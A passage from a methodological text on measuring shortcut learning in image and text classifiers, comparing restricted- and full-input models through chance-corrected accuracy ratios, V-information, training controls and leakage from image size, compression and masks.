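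For δ-SNLI, s_r/(A_r − c) is 0.011/0.15, or about 0.074, and s_f/(A_f − c) is 0.009/0.32, or about 0.028. If the covariance is zero, the square root of the sum of their squares is 0.079, and multiplying it by the corrected ratio, 0.47, gives a standard error of 0.037. An approximate 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the ratio, is 0.40 to 0.54. For SNLI, which has 10,000 test examples, the same calculation gives an interval of 0.62 to 0.65.

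The corrected ratios therefore differ by much more than test-set noise can easily explain. The intervals for the raw ratios overlap, at about 0.76–0.78 for SNLI and 0.76–0.82 for δ-SNLI. Noise could therefore explain why δ-SNLI's raw ratio is slightly higher, so the correction did not reverse a reliable ranking.

Assuming zero covariance probably makes these intervals slightly too wide. If the two δ-SNLI models were both right on 58% of examples, instead of the 53% expected from unrelated errors, the standard error would fall from 0.037 to 0.034. Anyone with both models' predictions on each example can calculate the overlap instead of assuming it.

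A paired bootstrap takes the overlap into account automatically:

1. Draw n examples at random from the test set, allowing repeats.
2. For each example drawn, take the results of both models together.
3. Calculate A_r, A_f, c and the ratio on this new sample.
4. Repeat about 2,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the ratios.

Both methods need to account for examples that come in groups. SNLI's workers wrote three hypotheses for each caption, and the three may be easy or hard together, so the bootstrap should draw whole captions with all their hypotheses. Miller found that accounting for groups roughly tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

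Neither the approximation nor an ordinary bootstrap works well when the full model is close to chance. Franz recommends them only if the denominator's standard error is less than a third of its value. In the earlier example with accuracies of 0.53 and 0.55, a test set of 500 examples would give the full model a standard error of 0.022, which is 44% of the 0.05 denominator. The approximation would give an interval from −0.4 to 1.6. Fieller's method, which Franz recommends for such cases, gives −0.3 to 5.3 if the models' errors are unrelated. If the denominator is even closer to zero, Fieller's interval has no limits, which is correct because the data then provide almost no information about the ratio.

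### Uncertainty from training

Training also involves chance. A random seed sets the network's initial weights and the order of its training examples, so two seeds can produce models that behave differently. A bootstrap over test examples can't detect this variation because it uses the same two trained models every time.

In *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Early Training Dynamics* (2023), Murali, Yu and colleagues trained networks on pictures with a handwritten digit in the bottom half and a small white patch in the top half that marked one of the two classes. Over four runs, accuracy on ordinary test pictures was 99.97% (± 0.04 points). When they blanked out the top half, accuracy averaged 68.78% (± 20.03 points), so models with nearly identical ordinary accuracy had learned to use the digit to very different degrees.

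Researchers should train several restricted and several full models with different seeds. If the dataset has no official test set, they should also repeat the random split into training and test data. The restricted and full models should use the same split in each repeat, or differences between splits will look like differences between inputs.

Averaging the accuracies across runs before dividing is best, because a single run with a denominator near zero can dominate an average of separate ratios. Picking the best run of each model is worse, since it favours whichever model varies more. With few runs, no formula gives a very trustworthy interval, so publishing every run's accuracies is more useful.

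### Differences in accuracy

The simplest alternative to a ratio is the difference A_f − A_r, which is 21 points for SNLI and 17 for δ-SNLI. Chance accuracy cancels out in the subtraction, and the difference stays stable when the full model is weak. Unlike a ratio, the difference directly measures how much accuracy the rest of the input added.

However, the same difference in accuracy can occur whether the cue is useless or very useful. On a two-class task, a 17-point gap could separate a restricted model at 0.50, which is chance, from a full model at 0.67, or a restricted model at 0.82 from a full model at 0.99. A report therefore has to give both the difference and the restricted model's lead over chance.

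Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, instead measure the harm a shortcut does, as an increase in error rate. They train one network on clean data and another on data with an added shortcut, such as a watermark that matches the class, then compare their error rates on clean test images. A model trained on restricted features can't measure this harm, but their method requires clean training data, which researchers who suspect their dataset contains shortcuts often don't have.

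### The area under the ROC curve

Many classifiers give each example a score and label it positive if the score passes a threshold. The ROC curve plots the share of positive examples the classifier labels positive against the share of negative examples it labels positive, as the threshold varies. The area under this curve, called the AUC, depends only on how well the classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones, so guessing gives 0.5 however unequal the classes are.

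AUC can reflect predictive information that accuracy misses. Suppose 85% of examples are negative, and the restricted model scores positive examples somewhat higher than negative ones but never above the classification threshold. It labels every example negative, so its corrected accuracy ratio is 0, but its AUC is above 0.5.

A ratio of AUCs needs correcting for chance too. Meister and colleagues report AUCs of 0.934 for whole photographs and 0.796 with the person's outline blacked out, a raw ratio of 0.85. Subtracting the chance AUC of 0.5 from both numbers lowers the ratio to 0.68. For more than two classes, researchers have to average several AUCs, and the result depends on how they average them.

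### Usable information

Accuracy counts a correct answer the same whether the model gave it a high or a low probability. Log loss reflects the difference because it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits, so a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 bits, 0.5 gives 1 bit and 0.25 gives 2 bits.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use log loss to define V-information, where V is a family of models, such as all versions of BERT that training could produce:

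I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss that any model in the family can reach when predicting the label Y from the input X. H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without any input. V-information is H_V(Y) minus H_V(Y | X), the amount of information about the label that this family can extract from the input. For example, encrypting a text reduces the V-information to about zero for an ordinary text classifier, even though the text keeps its information in the classical sense because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it.

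*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) estimates V-information by training one model on the inputs and another on empty text, then subtracting the first model's log loss on new examples from the second's. Doing this for both restricted and full inputs gives a ratio of usable information with the same form as the corrected accuracy ratio, except that the log loss of the model trained on empty text replaces c.

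The two ratios can differ considerably. In Feng and colleagues' results, BERT reaches 70.10% accuracy on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 88.28% from both sentences, which gives a corrected ratio of 0.67. Ethayarajh and colleagues' figures for BERT average about 0.57 bits from the hypothesis and 1.19 bits from both sentences, a ratio of 0.48. The model can often predict the right label from the hypothesis alone, but it probably assigns that label a lower probability than it would with the premise, and accuracy doesn't measure that difference.

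The result also depends on the model family. In a set of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that 50 potentially offensive words carried 0.490 of the 0.724 bits that BERT could use, or 68%. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, used a different language model and a hand-picked list of offensive words, and got 0.563 of 0.649 bits, or 87%. They point out that offensive words should help to detect hate speech, but the worry is that these words provide almost all the usable information.

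A variant called conditional V-information measures how much one input adds to another. It is the log loss with only the other input minus the log loss with both. Ethayarajh and colleagues used it to check whether the offensive words merely showed that a tweet was negative. The words still added 0.482 bits when the model was also given the tweet's sentiment, nearly all of their original 0.490, so the two cues were largely separate, which two accuracy ratios could not have shown.

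Log loss is sensitive to overtraining. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained for ten passes through SNLI, the estimated information fell sharply while accuracy barely declined, because the models assigned lower probabilities to correct labels long before they began predicting wrong ones. If one model trains for too long and the other doesn't, the information ratio can change a lot even though the accuracy ratio looks normal.

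### Ratios for individual classes

An average over the whole test set can hide a cue that mostly affects one class. Calculating accuracy separately for each class can also mislead, because a model that always answers "entailment" gets every entailment example right. A high score for that class may therefore show only that the model favours the label.

Usable information is safer here, because a model that always bets heavily on one label pays for it in the other classes. Ethayarajh and colleagues report these averages for BERT on SNLI, in bits:

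| Class | Both sentences | Both sentences, words shuffled | Hypothesis only | Only words that appear in both sentences | Premise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1.188 | 1.130 | 0.573 | 0.415 | 0.032 |
| Neutral | 1.064 | 0.984 | 0.553 | 0.177 | −0.016 |
| Contradiction | 1.309 | 1.224 | 0.585 | 0.298 | −0.016 |

The premise alone is useless for predicting the label, as expected, because workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every caption. The hypothesis alone provides between 45% and 52% of the information for each class. The shared words provide 35% for entailment but only 17% for neutral pairs, probably because reusing a caption's words is an easy way to write a true sentence about it. Reporting only the 25% share over all three classes would hide how much more the shared words help with entailment.

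## Making the two training runs comparable

The accuracy ratio should depend only on the information in the inputs, but it also depends on how well each model trains. The ratio is too low when the restricted model trains poorly and too high when the full model does.

### Conditions to match

| Condition | Example of a problem | Error in the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and capacity | The full model is larger | Usually too low |
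| Number of training examples | The restricted model has fewer, because masking failed on some images | Too low |
| Identity of the examples | Masking failed on the hardest images, so only the full model has to classify them | Too high |
| Train and test splits | Only the restricted test set contains near-copies of training images | Too high |
| Class balance | The two test sets have different shares of the common class | Either way |
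| Starting weights | Both models start from weights learned on ordinary photographs | Usually too low |
| Augmentation (random changes to training examples) | The changes affect colour, and the cue is a colour | Too low |
| Optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) | Its settings suit only full inputs | Too low |
| Training length | Training ends while the restricted model is still improving | Too low |
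| Stopping rule | The researcher picks the best epoch by test score, but only for the restricted model | Too high |

Several of these errors can occur when both models are trained in exactly the same way, because a training setup can suit full inputs better than restricted ones.

A simple way to keep the architecture fixed is to replace the missing part of the input with zeros. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) trained agents to follow written directions through photographed houses. The agent without vision received zeros instead of images, so it had as many parameters as the full agent. The choice of shared architecture still affects the result. Zeng and colleagues' scores on shuffled pixels give a corrected ratio of 0.39 for ConvNeXt-Tiny and 0.57 for ResNet-34.

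If a transformation fails on some examples, the researcher should drop them from both datasets. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) needed lung outlines to hide the lungs in chest X-rays. They discarded every X-ray without a good outline and used the remaining 93,203 for all versions, including the full images.

Class balance is easy to get wrong. Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis*, cut 20-by-20-pixel squares from the images in 13 cancer datasets and trained four standard networks on the squares and on the whole images, with the same settings. On the skin lesion dataset ISIC-2018, the networks trained on squares reached about 63% accuracy but detected fewer than 9% of the cancers. The paper compares that accuracy with a chance level of 50%, but the scores for whole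 images imply that about 38% of the test images showed cancer, so always answering "no cancer" would score about 62%. For DenseNet-121, one of the four networks, the corrected ratio is about 0.36 if the chance level c is 0.50, but close to 0 if c is 0.62.

Their results on PathMNIST, a set of bowel tissue images, have the same problem. They report using equal numbers of images per class, yet one network scored 81.36% on squares from each of three corners. Its other scores on those squares match those of a model that gives every image the same label. The test set must therefore have contained far more images of one class than the other, so the 81.36% is not evidence of a shortcut.

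### Why pretrained weights favour natural-looking inputs

Researchers often start with a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and then train it further on their own data. It can already detect edges, textures and parts of objects. These features appear in whole photographs but hardly at all in images with shuffled pixels, so pretraining usually helps the full model more than the restricted one.

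In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) cut images into blocks, shuffled the blocks, and trained networks on the resulting images, starting from either ImageNet weights or random weights. On photographs and clipart, the relative benefit of pretraining for accuracy shrank as the blocks got smaller. On quick hand drawings, it did not shrink, perhaps because drawings look so unlike photographs.

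Random starting weights remove this advantage, but if training is short, they could hold back the restricted model even more than pretraining does. Networks trained from random weights learned much more slowly as the blocks got smaller, whereas pretrained networks kept a fairly steady pace.

Further training doesn't necessarily erase the effect of the starting weights. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) found that weights generally stayed near their pretrained values, especially where pretraining helped most. Sourget and colleagues froze most of their pretrained network, so its early layers could not adapt to masked images.

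The size of the effect varies by dataset. When Okonoda and colleagues trained networks on ISIC-2016 for 15 epochs with and without pretraining, pretraining improved accuracy on whole images. It made little difference on the small squares, except for VGG-16, which did substantially better. The safest approach is to run the comparison both with and without pretraining, and to train until both models stop improving.

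### How augmentation can destroy the cue

Augmentation trains a network to ignore differences that shouldn't affect the label. Random changes of hue, for example, make it less likely to depend on an object's exact colour. But if the suspected shortcut is a colour, these changes damage the only information the restricted model has. If a field is green in one epoch and yellow in the next, its colour is a poor clue that the animal is a cow. The full model loses this clue too, but it can still use the animal's shape.

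Zeng and colleagues replaced each image with its mean colour but kept random brightness and contrast changes, which alter that colour. Their 48.5% accuracy may therefore understate how well mean colour predicts which dataset an image came from.

Random crops can cause similar damage when the cue is near the edge of the image. Neyshabur and colleagues turned off random crops and flips for shuffled images because they no longer made sense and made training very unstable.

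A researcher can remove a harmful augmentation from both training runs or only from the restricted model's run. Removing it from both keeps the recipes identical, but the full model may then memorise more and score lower on new images, which raises the ratio. Removing it only from the restricted model's run avoids this but means the recipes differ.

### When to stop training

Two models can train for the same number of epochs and still be at different stages of learning. A common alternative to fixing the number of epochs is early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on separate validation data stops improving. Sourget and colleagues stopped every model after ten epochs without a large enough improvement, so the models could train for different lengths of time.

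The validation data should contain the suspected cue in the same proportions as the training data. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes networks trained on images with shortcuts, with early stopping based on validation images where the shortcuts no longer predicted the label. Under this rule, one large network showed a noticeably weaker sign of shortcut learning, which became much more pronounced when the validation images kept the correlation. The paper suggests that the balanced validation set had stopped training before the network fully learned the shortcut. In a two-model comparison, such a validation set would be even worse for the restricted model, because its validation accuracy would stay near chance however well it learned the cue, and training would stop almost immediately.

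Training settings also affect which cues the full model learns. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) reports that long training and a large learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) increased reliance on shortcuts.

### Identical recipes or separate tuning

A researcher can train both models with the same settings or search for the best settings for each. The case for identical settings is that any difference in accuracy must come from the inputs and how the training recipe handles them, not from extra tuning of one model. Identical settings also prevent a researcher who expects to find a shortcut from adjusting the restricted model until it scores well.

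Reusing the settings tuned on full inputs takes much less computation than tuning them again for each restricted version. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, made 540 datasets by removing different pixels from photographs, and trained five networks on each. They tuned the settings on the untouched photographs and reused them for every modified version. With a random 90% of the pixels replaced by the average colour, ImageNet accuracy was still 63.53%, compared with 76.68% for untouched photographs. The ratio of the two accuracies is about 0.83, whether or not the 0.1% expected by chance is first subtracted from each.

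Settings tuned on full inputs may work badly on restricted inputs. Hooker and colleagues chose learning rates from 0.1 to 1.0 even across their three datasets of ordinary photographs. There is no particular reason to expect the same learning rate to be best for both a photograph and a random tenth of its pixels, and if it isn't, the figure of 0.83 is too low.

Even when both models use the same training recipe, the ratio can depend on which recipe it is. Thomason and colleagues trained their navigation agents with teacher forcing and with student forcing. In teacher forcing, the agent always takes the correct next step during training, whatever it predicted. In student forcing, it takes the step it chose, so it also sees what happens after a mistake. The figures below are success rates in unfamiliar houses. Both agents also knew their previous move and which moves were available.

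| Training method | Without images | With images | Raw ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 22.1% | 19.6% | 1.13 |
| Student forcing | 13.9% | 21.8% | 0.64 |

The images seem useless or even harmful with teacher forcing, but make a large difference with student forcing. The houses, the architecture and the information in the inputs were the same in both cases, so each ratio depends on the training method as well as the data.

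Tuning each model separately is a more direct way to measure sufficiency, meaning how well a type of model can predict the label from the cue. A poor score caused by badly chosen settings is irrelevant to that question. V-information similarly depends on the best model in a family.

When the two models are tuned separately, both need the same search budget, because trying more settings gives more chances of a lucky score. For example, the researcher could try the same 12 combinations of learning rate and training length for each model, choose the best by validation accuracy and use the test set only once. Zeng and colleagues searched 12 such combinations for their caption classifier but kept almost the same recipe for all their image classifiers.

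Researchers who can run both comparisons should report both results. Suppose chance is 0.50, the full model scores 0.90, and the restricted model scores 0.65 with the full model's settings and 0.74 with settings tuned for it. The ratios, corrected for chance, are 0.38 and 0.60. The higher ratio is the better estimate of how predictive the cue is, and the gap shows how much the result depends on the training settings. If only one comparison is possible, giving both models an equal hyperparameter search is better than using identical settings, because it applies the same procedure to both without assuming that the same settings suit both inputs.

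### Classifying skin lesions without seeing them

*(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* is an early example of a comparison with identical recipes. Its researchers made four versions of each image:

- the intact photograph;
- the photograph with the lesion blacked out along its outline;
- the photograph with a black rectangle over the lesion;
- the photograph with a black box of at least 250 by 250 pixels, to hide the lesion's size as well.

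The images measured 299 by 299 pixels, so the large box covered about 70% of each one, or less if the lesion was off-centre and part of the box fell outside the frame.

The researchers trained an Inception-v4 network on each version, starting from ImageNet weights and using the same learning rates and augmentation. The datasets were too small to set aside validation data, so the researchers tested every network after epoch 60. They used 2,594 images from the ISIC Archive, a large public collection of skin lesion photographs. They split these images at random ten times, 70% for training and 30% for testing, and used the same ten splits for all four versions. In a harder test, they trained on all the ISIC images and tested on 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection for doctors.

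The original paper shows the scores in charts, but *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020) gives the average AUCs as numbers. The corrected ratios use those averages and a chance AUC of 50%.

| Version | AUC on ISIC | Corrected ratio | AUC on the Atlas | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 86.3% | – | 83.5% | – |
| Lesion blacked out | 77.3% | 0.75 | 72.3% | 0.67 |
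| Rectangle over lesion | 77.1% | 0.75 | 71.3% | 0.64 |
| About 70% covered | 71.1% | 0.58 | 71.5% | 0.64 |

As a check, the researchers also trained and tested the network on images containing only zeros, and got an AUC of 50%.

The paper stresses that networks given images with the lesion hidden beat the 67% AUC of 157 German dermatologists who judged 100 photographs in an online questionnaire. This comparison is not very informative, because the dermatologists saw a different selection of images and the ISIC network had trained on photographs from the same collection as its test images. How far the networks' AUCs exceeded 50%, the level expected from chance, is much better evidence that something other than the lesion predicted the diagnosis.

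The shared recipe probably lowered the restricted models' performance. Random hue changes of up to 20% in either direction obscured differences in skin tone. Random crops, which kept 75% to 100% of the image, cut into the border, the only part still visible around the large box. The ImageNet weights suited intact photographs best. With separate tuning, the ratios might well have been higher.

### Later work on skin images

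Bissoto and colleagues repeated the experiment after replacing everything around the lesion with the average of the training images. With the large box, the AUC on ISIC fell from 71.1% to 59.8%, so more than half of the above-chance performance had come from the visible background. The rest probably came from the box's position and, for very large lesions, its size.

They then labelled seven possible cues by hand in both collections: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink markings and coloured patches. Each correlated only modestly with the diagnosis. The networks may have combined many weak cues, but the researchers think the main cues were more likely subtle differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see. The Atlas has no gel borders or patches, so those two can't explain the 71.5% AUC there.

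Some visible cues predict the diagnosis for plausible reasons. *CAMEO* notes that doctors measure the lesions that worry them, so a ruler in the image predicts cancer regardless of how the lesion looks. Skin tone can also predict the diagnosis if one condition is photographed more often on lighter skin.

*Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) describes how Nauta and colleagues tested whether a classifier relied on coloured patches. They trained it on ISIC images in which only benign lesions had the patches. When they added patches to images of malignant lesions, the classifier misdiagnosed significantly more of them.

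Sourget and colleagues applied a similar masking design to chest X-rays. For effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, they got AUCs between 0.85 and 0.93 when they trained and tested on the same version of the images, even with a rectangle hiding the lungs. Some of this performance may be legitimate, because the fluid can be visible outside the masked area.

### A protocol of controls

The easiest control is to train the model on blank inputs, where its accuracy should match c. This would have exposed the problem with the PathMNIST squares, because a network trained on blank images could also have scored 81.36%. AUC can't reveal class imbalance in this way, but an AUC other than 50% on blank inputs means there is a programming error.

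The null input has to be completely empty. When Thomason and colleagues replaced both the images and the directions with zeros, their agent still received its previous move and the available moves as input. Under teacher forcing, it succeeded in 17.1% of attempts in unfamiliar houses, slightly more than the 16.3% for the published baseline, which walked in a random direction.

As a further check, the researcher can shuffle the labels at random, keeping the class sizes the same, then remake the restricted inputs and train a new model. This model should do no better than chance. If it does better, the procedure for making the inputs is probably adding information about the label, for example through a mask whose colour depends on the class. To test the split between training and test sets, the researcher can instead give all images of each patient the same random label. A model can then beat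 chance only by recognising patients who appear in both sets. Repeating the shuffle many times also shows how high a score can get by luck.

A planted cue shows whether the restricted model can learn a cue that is known to be there. Suppose two classes are equally common, and the researcher adds a small patch that indicates the right class in 80% of the images. A model that sees only the patch can score 80%. If it scores 62%, the training recipe or the input transformation is at fault, and a low score for a natural cue would mean little. Repeating the test with different percentages shows how weak a cue the method can detect. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a series of this kind, in which researchers added a coloured square to between 0% and 100% of the training images labelled "dog" and trained a new network at each of 17 levels.

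The planted cue also has to be common enough to affect accuracy. In a balanced two-class dataset, a perfectly reliable cue in 1% of the examples raises the best cue-only accuracy from 50% to only 50.5%. Yet *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted actors' names in reviews and found that a cue in 1% of the data was enough to make the classifier misclassify every review in which the name pointed to the wrong sentiment.

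An artificial patch may be easier to learn than a real cue. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) instead strengthened a natural cue by removing images of benign lesions that had surgical markings from the training data and duplicating images of malignant lesions that had them. The result looks more realistic, but it changes the class balance, so both models need to be trained on the same altered dataset.

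Learning curves show whether each model has trained enough. If validation accuracy, plotted after each epoch, is still rising at the end, the model should be trained for longer. A second curve plots accuracy against the number of training examples. A model may learn a simple cue from a few hundred examples but need many thousands to learn the core feature, in which case the ratio of the restricted model's accuracy to the full model's will fall as the dataset grows.

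Sourget and colleagues' results on eye photographs illustrate the danger of a small dataset. They had 1,345 images for detecting glaucoma, which doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The AUC was 0.68 for full images but 0.78 for the disc alone. Since the full images include the disc, the model trained on them had clearly not learned everything it could. With the disc blacked out, the AUC was 0.58, which gives a corrected ratio of 0.44. Using the disc-only score in the denominator instead would lower the ratio to 0.29.

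Finally, both models should be tested on data from another source, with c recalculated for the new test set. If the restricted model drops to chance and the full model doesn't, the cue was specific to the original dataset and the full model had also learned something else. In the skin lesion experiment, with 70% of the image covered, the restricted model did as well on the Atlas as on ISIC. The two collections may share shortcuts, as the researchers suggest, or the skin around a lesion may carry real diagnostic information. A cue that works on a second dataset can therefore still be a shortcut, and a third collection with different equipment and procedures would be a stronger test.

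## Information that survives or is added by the transformation

The accuracy ratio is misleading if the restricted inputs contain more than the suspected cue, even when both training runs are fair. This problem, called leakage, happens when the transformation fails to remove information it should have removed, or when it adds a new cue.

A crop meant to remove a cow may leave its ear in a corner, and a mask whose colour depends on the class adds a clue that the original photographs did not contain. Either mistake raises the restricted model's accuracy, so the ratio overstates how well the suspected cue predicts the label.

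### Traces of an image's original size

Networks usually need inputs of one fixed size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, so researchers resize every image. Enlarging an image that is 100 pixels wide adds pixels with estimated values, which makes it look smooth and slightly blurred. Shrinking an image that is 640 pixels wide packs its detail into fewer pixels, so it looks crisp. The resized images have the same dimensions, but a network may still be able to distinguish the ones that were originally small.

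Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that such traces are the main reason networks can tell the image collections YFCC, CC and DataComp apart. A network with only 7,000 parameters did far better at this task than people with a background in machine learning, and they found it odd that this could happen if the task required understanding the pictures. When they plotted the average of each image's height and width, the collections had clearly different distributions. They also trained three networks on 10,000 images per collection, and most of the networks' mistakes were on images of sizes that several collections shared.

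This pattern alone doesn't show that the networks used size, because images of different sizes may also show different things. Saleknia and Sabokrou therefore ran three experiments:

- They gave the trained networks 1,000 computer-generated textures with no recognisable content at each of two sizes. DataComp has the most images around 100 pixels, and CC has the most around 640.
- They resized every image to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224 by 224, to weaken the traces of its original size.
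- They resized each image to 224 by 224 pixels, returned it to its original size, and took the difference between the result and the original. They trained new networks on these differences, which they call residual images.

| Result | ConvNeXt V2 | MViTv2 | EfficientViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-pixel textures assigned to DataComp | 80.8% | 74.6% | 83.1% |
| 640-pixel textures assigned to CC | 51.0% | 49.3% | 57.1% |
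| Accuracy on ordinary images | 84.21% | 86.53% | 85.01% |
| Accuracy on images resized twice | 70.91% | 68.36% | 71.64% |
| Accuracy on residual images | 88.46% | 89.37% | 88.87% |

The texture experiment provides the best evidence that the networks relied on size, because it tested networks that had already learned the ordinary task. ConvNeXt V2 assigned 80.8% of the small textures to DataComp but only 22.6% of the large ones. However, the textures contain no people, products or landscapes, so the result doesn't show how much size matters when a network can also use content.

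The second experiment is harder to interpret because resizing twice destroys real detail as well as traces of size. A 112 by 112 image has a quarter as many pixels as a 224 by 224 one. Even so, ConvNeXt V2 kept about 74% of its above-chance accuracy. Some of that accuracy may still come from size, since Saleknia and Sabokrou say the procedure didn't remove the traces completely.

An earlier result also suggests that size isn't the whole explanation. When Liu and He reduced the images to 64 by 64 pixels, their network scored 78.4%, only about six points below its score on ordinary images. Nearly every image must have shrunk, so enlargement should have caused little blur. However, they used 100 times as many training images, which may have offset the loss of detail.

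The two groups also disagree about why accuracy rises with more training data. Liu and He took this as a sign that the network was learning general patterns. Saleknia and Sabokrou suggest that more images give a better estimate of the sizes in each collection. Their own plots are evidence against this, because 2,000 images from CC already matched the collection's full size distribution almost perfectly. In Liu and He's experiments, accuracy kept rising far beyond that point, from 80.1% with 100,000 images per collection to 84.7% with a million. The size explanation could still be right if networks need many images to learn how to detect size from blur.

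### How the ratio can exceed 1

For ConvNeXt V2, the raw ratio of residual to ordinary accuracy is 88.46 / 84.21, or 1.05, and it rises to 1.08 after correcting for chance. A residual image isn't a reduced version of what the full model received, so the ratio can exceed 1.

The full model received the image after resizing to 224 by 224 pixels. The residual contains whatever that resizing changed, so it includes detail that the full model never had. Shrinking a 640-pixel photograph removes a lot of detail, which leaves a residual full of fine lines. A 100-pixel image loses almost nothing when it is enlarged and then returned to its original size, so its residual is nearly blank. The amount of detail in the residual is therefore a much more direct clue to the original size than the slight blur in an ordinary resized image.

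By the data processing inequality, blurring, cropping or otherwise processing an image can't add information about its label, provided that the procedure uses only the image and random numbers. If the restricted input is computed this way from the full model's input, an ideal classifier can't do better with it than with the full input. Saleknia and Sabokrou computed their residuals from the original files rather than from the full model's input, so this limit doesn't apply to their comparison.

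The ratio can also exceed 1 without extra information if the transformation makes a cue easier to learn, because real networks are not ideal classifiers. To separate these explanations, a researcher could compute the residuals from the 224-pixel images instead. If the ratio stayed above 1, extra information from the original files couldn't be the reason.

Residual images also contain some of the picture's content. Subtracting a smoothed copy of a photograph leaves edges and fine texture, much like the high-frequency images with which Zeng and colleagues got 79.2% accuracy. So the networks trained on residual images could have used the shapes of objects as well as traces of resizing.

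### Evidence that content matters too

Zeng and colleagues used an autoencoder network to suppress hidden processing traces by compressing and rebuilding each image. The network reduced each 256-by-256-pixel image to one-sixteenth as many numbers, yet accuracy fell only from 82.0% to 77.4%, preserving 91% of the above-chance accuracy.

This is good evidence against very delicate traces, but weaker evidence against traces of an image's original size. The autoencoder had to reproduce images that were already resized, so a faithful copy of an image blurred by enlargement would be blurred too. Zeng and colleagues say only that the autoencoder could reduce the traces, and they didn't show that the rebuilt images had lost them. Somebody could test this by training a classifier to predict each image's original size from its rebuilt version.

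They also shrank any image whose shorter side exceeded 500 pixels, and this hardly affected accuracy. Differences in size among the largest images therefore seem to matter little. However, this step left smaller images unchanged, which are the ones that enlargement blurs.

Zeng and colleagues' text experiments are more convincing because a caption contains no pixels. A classifier that received only a paragraph describing each image identified which collection the image came from 66.1% of the time. A simpler classifier, which received only a list of the ImageNet object classes in each image, scored 52.0%. Blur could have affected the output of the captioning and recognition models, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that those models may have their own biases. But blur alone seems unlikely to produce these scores, so the collections probably differ substantially in content.

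Saleknia and Sabokrou reach a different conclusion using clustering, which groups similar images without labels. They extracted features from each image with DINOv2, a network trained without labels to give similar outputs for different crops and recolourings of the same picture. They grouped the images into three clusters based on these features and matched each cluster to a collection in the way that gave the highest accuracy. The accuracy was 46.95%, compared with 33.3% by chance and 85.67% when they trained the same network on the collection labels. They conclude that classifiers greatly exaggerate the differences in content.

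In a test to check that clustering ignores traces of size, another network increased the resolution of DataComp images without changing their content. A DINOv2 network trained to tell the original and enlarged versions apart was right 95.36% of the time, while clustering scored 50.01%, which is chance. Clustering did work well where the classes differed clearly in content, with 81.80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

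However, a method that misses subtle traces of size may also miss subtle differences in content. Clustering finds the main groups in the data, such as landscapes, people and products, and all three collections contain all of these in different proportions. A trained classifier can combine many small differences in those proportions, but clustering has no labels to show which differences matter. The 66.1% from captions suggests that clustering missed a lot of real content. The match with the collections stayed weak when Saleknia and Sabokrou tried two to ten clusters and larger versions of DINOv2, but neither change would let clustering combine small differences as a classifier does.

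The experiments show that networks trained on these collections respond to traces of an image's original size, and that content also predicts the collection well. They don't show how much of the 82–87% accuracy comes from each, because many images could be classified correctly from either. A more direct test would draw images of the same original sizes from every collection and train new networks on them.

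### Traces of compression and cameras

Properties other than size can also leave invisible traces. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 pretrained image networks by training simple classifiers on their outputs. With some networks, these classifiers identified an image's compression setting, or how much it had been sharpened or resized, more than 80% of the time when choosing from between three and six options.

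Traces of the camera survived heavy masking. Ramos and colleagues covered the central 95% of each photograph to hide its content, then tried to identify which of nine manufacturers had made the camera. Accuracy was above 20% for every network trained on pairs of images and text, compared with 11% by chance. In a background test, a strip of grass from the edge of a photograph also contains traces of the camera. If one photographer took all the cow pictures and another took all the horse pictures, a model could score well on the strips without using the grass.

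In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) show that networks learn to use such traces to predict labels. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings and varied how often its images had that setting. As the link between class and setting became stronger, accuracy rose on test images with the same link and eventually fell on ordinary test images, because the networks had learned to use compression at the expense of content.

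### When the shape of a mask reveals the label

A mask can leak information even if it covers everything it was meant to cover. A striking example comes from research on attribution methods, which score each pixel by how much it contributed to a trained network's prediction. Hooker and colleagues designed a test of these scores called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR:

1. Train a network on ordinary images.
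2. Use the attribution method to rank the pixels in every training and test image.
3. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, such as the top 50%, with the dataset's average colour.
4. Train a new network on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

ROAR tests whether a method for ranking pixels by importance has found the important ones. It replaces the top-ranked pixels, retrains the network on the altered images, and measures accuracy, which should fall sharply if the ranking is right. Retraining makes a large difference. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original network scored only 0.5%, while a retrained network reached 63.53%. Because ROAR trains a second network, it is a kind of two-model comparison, in which the restricted input is everything except the pixels ranked most important.

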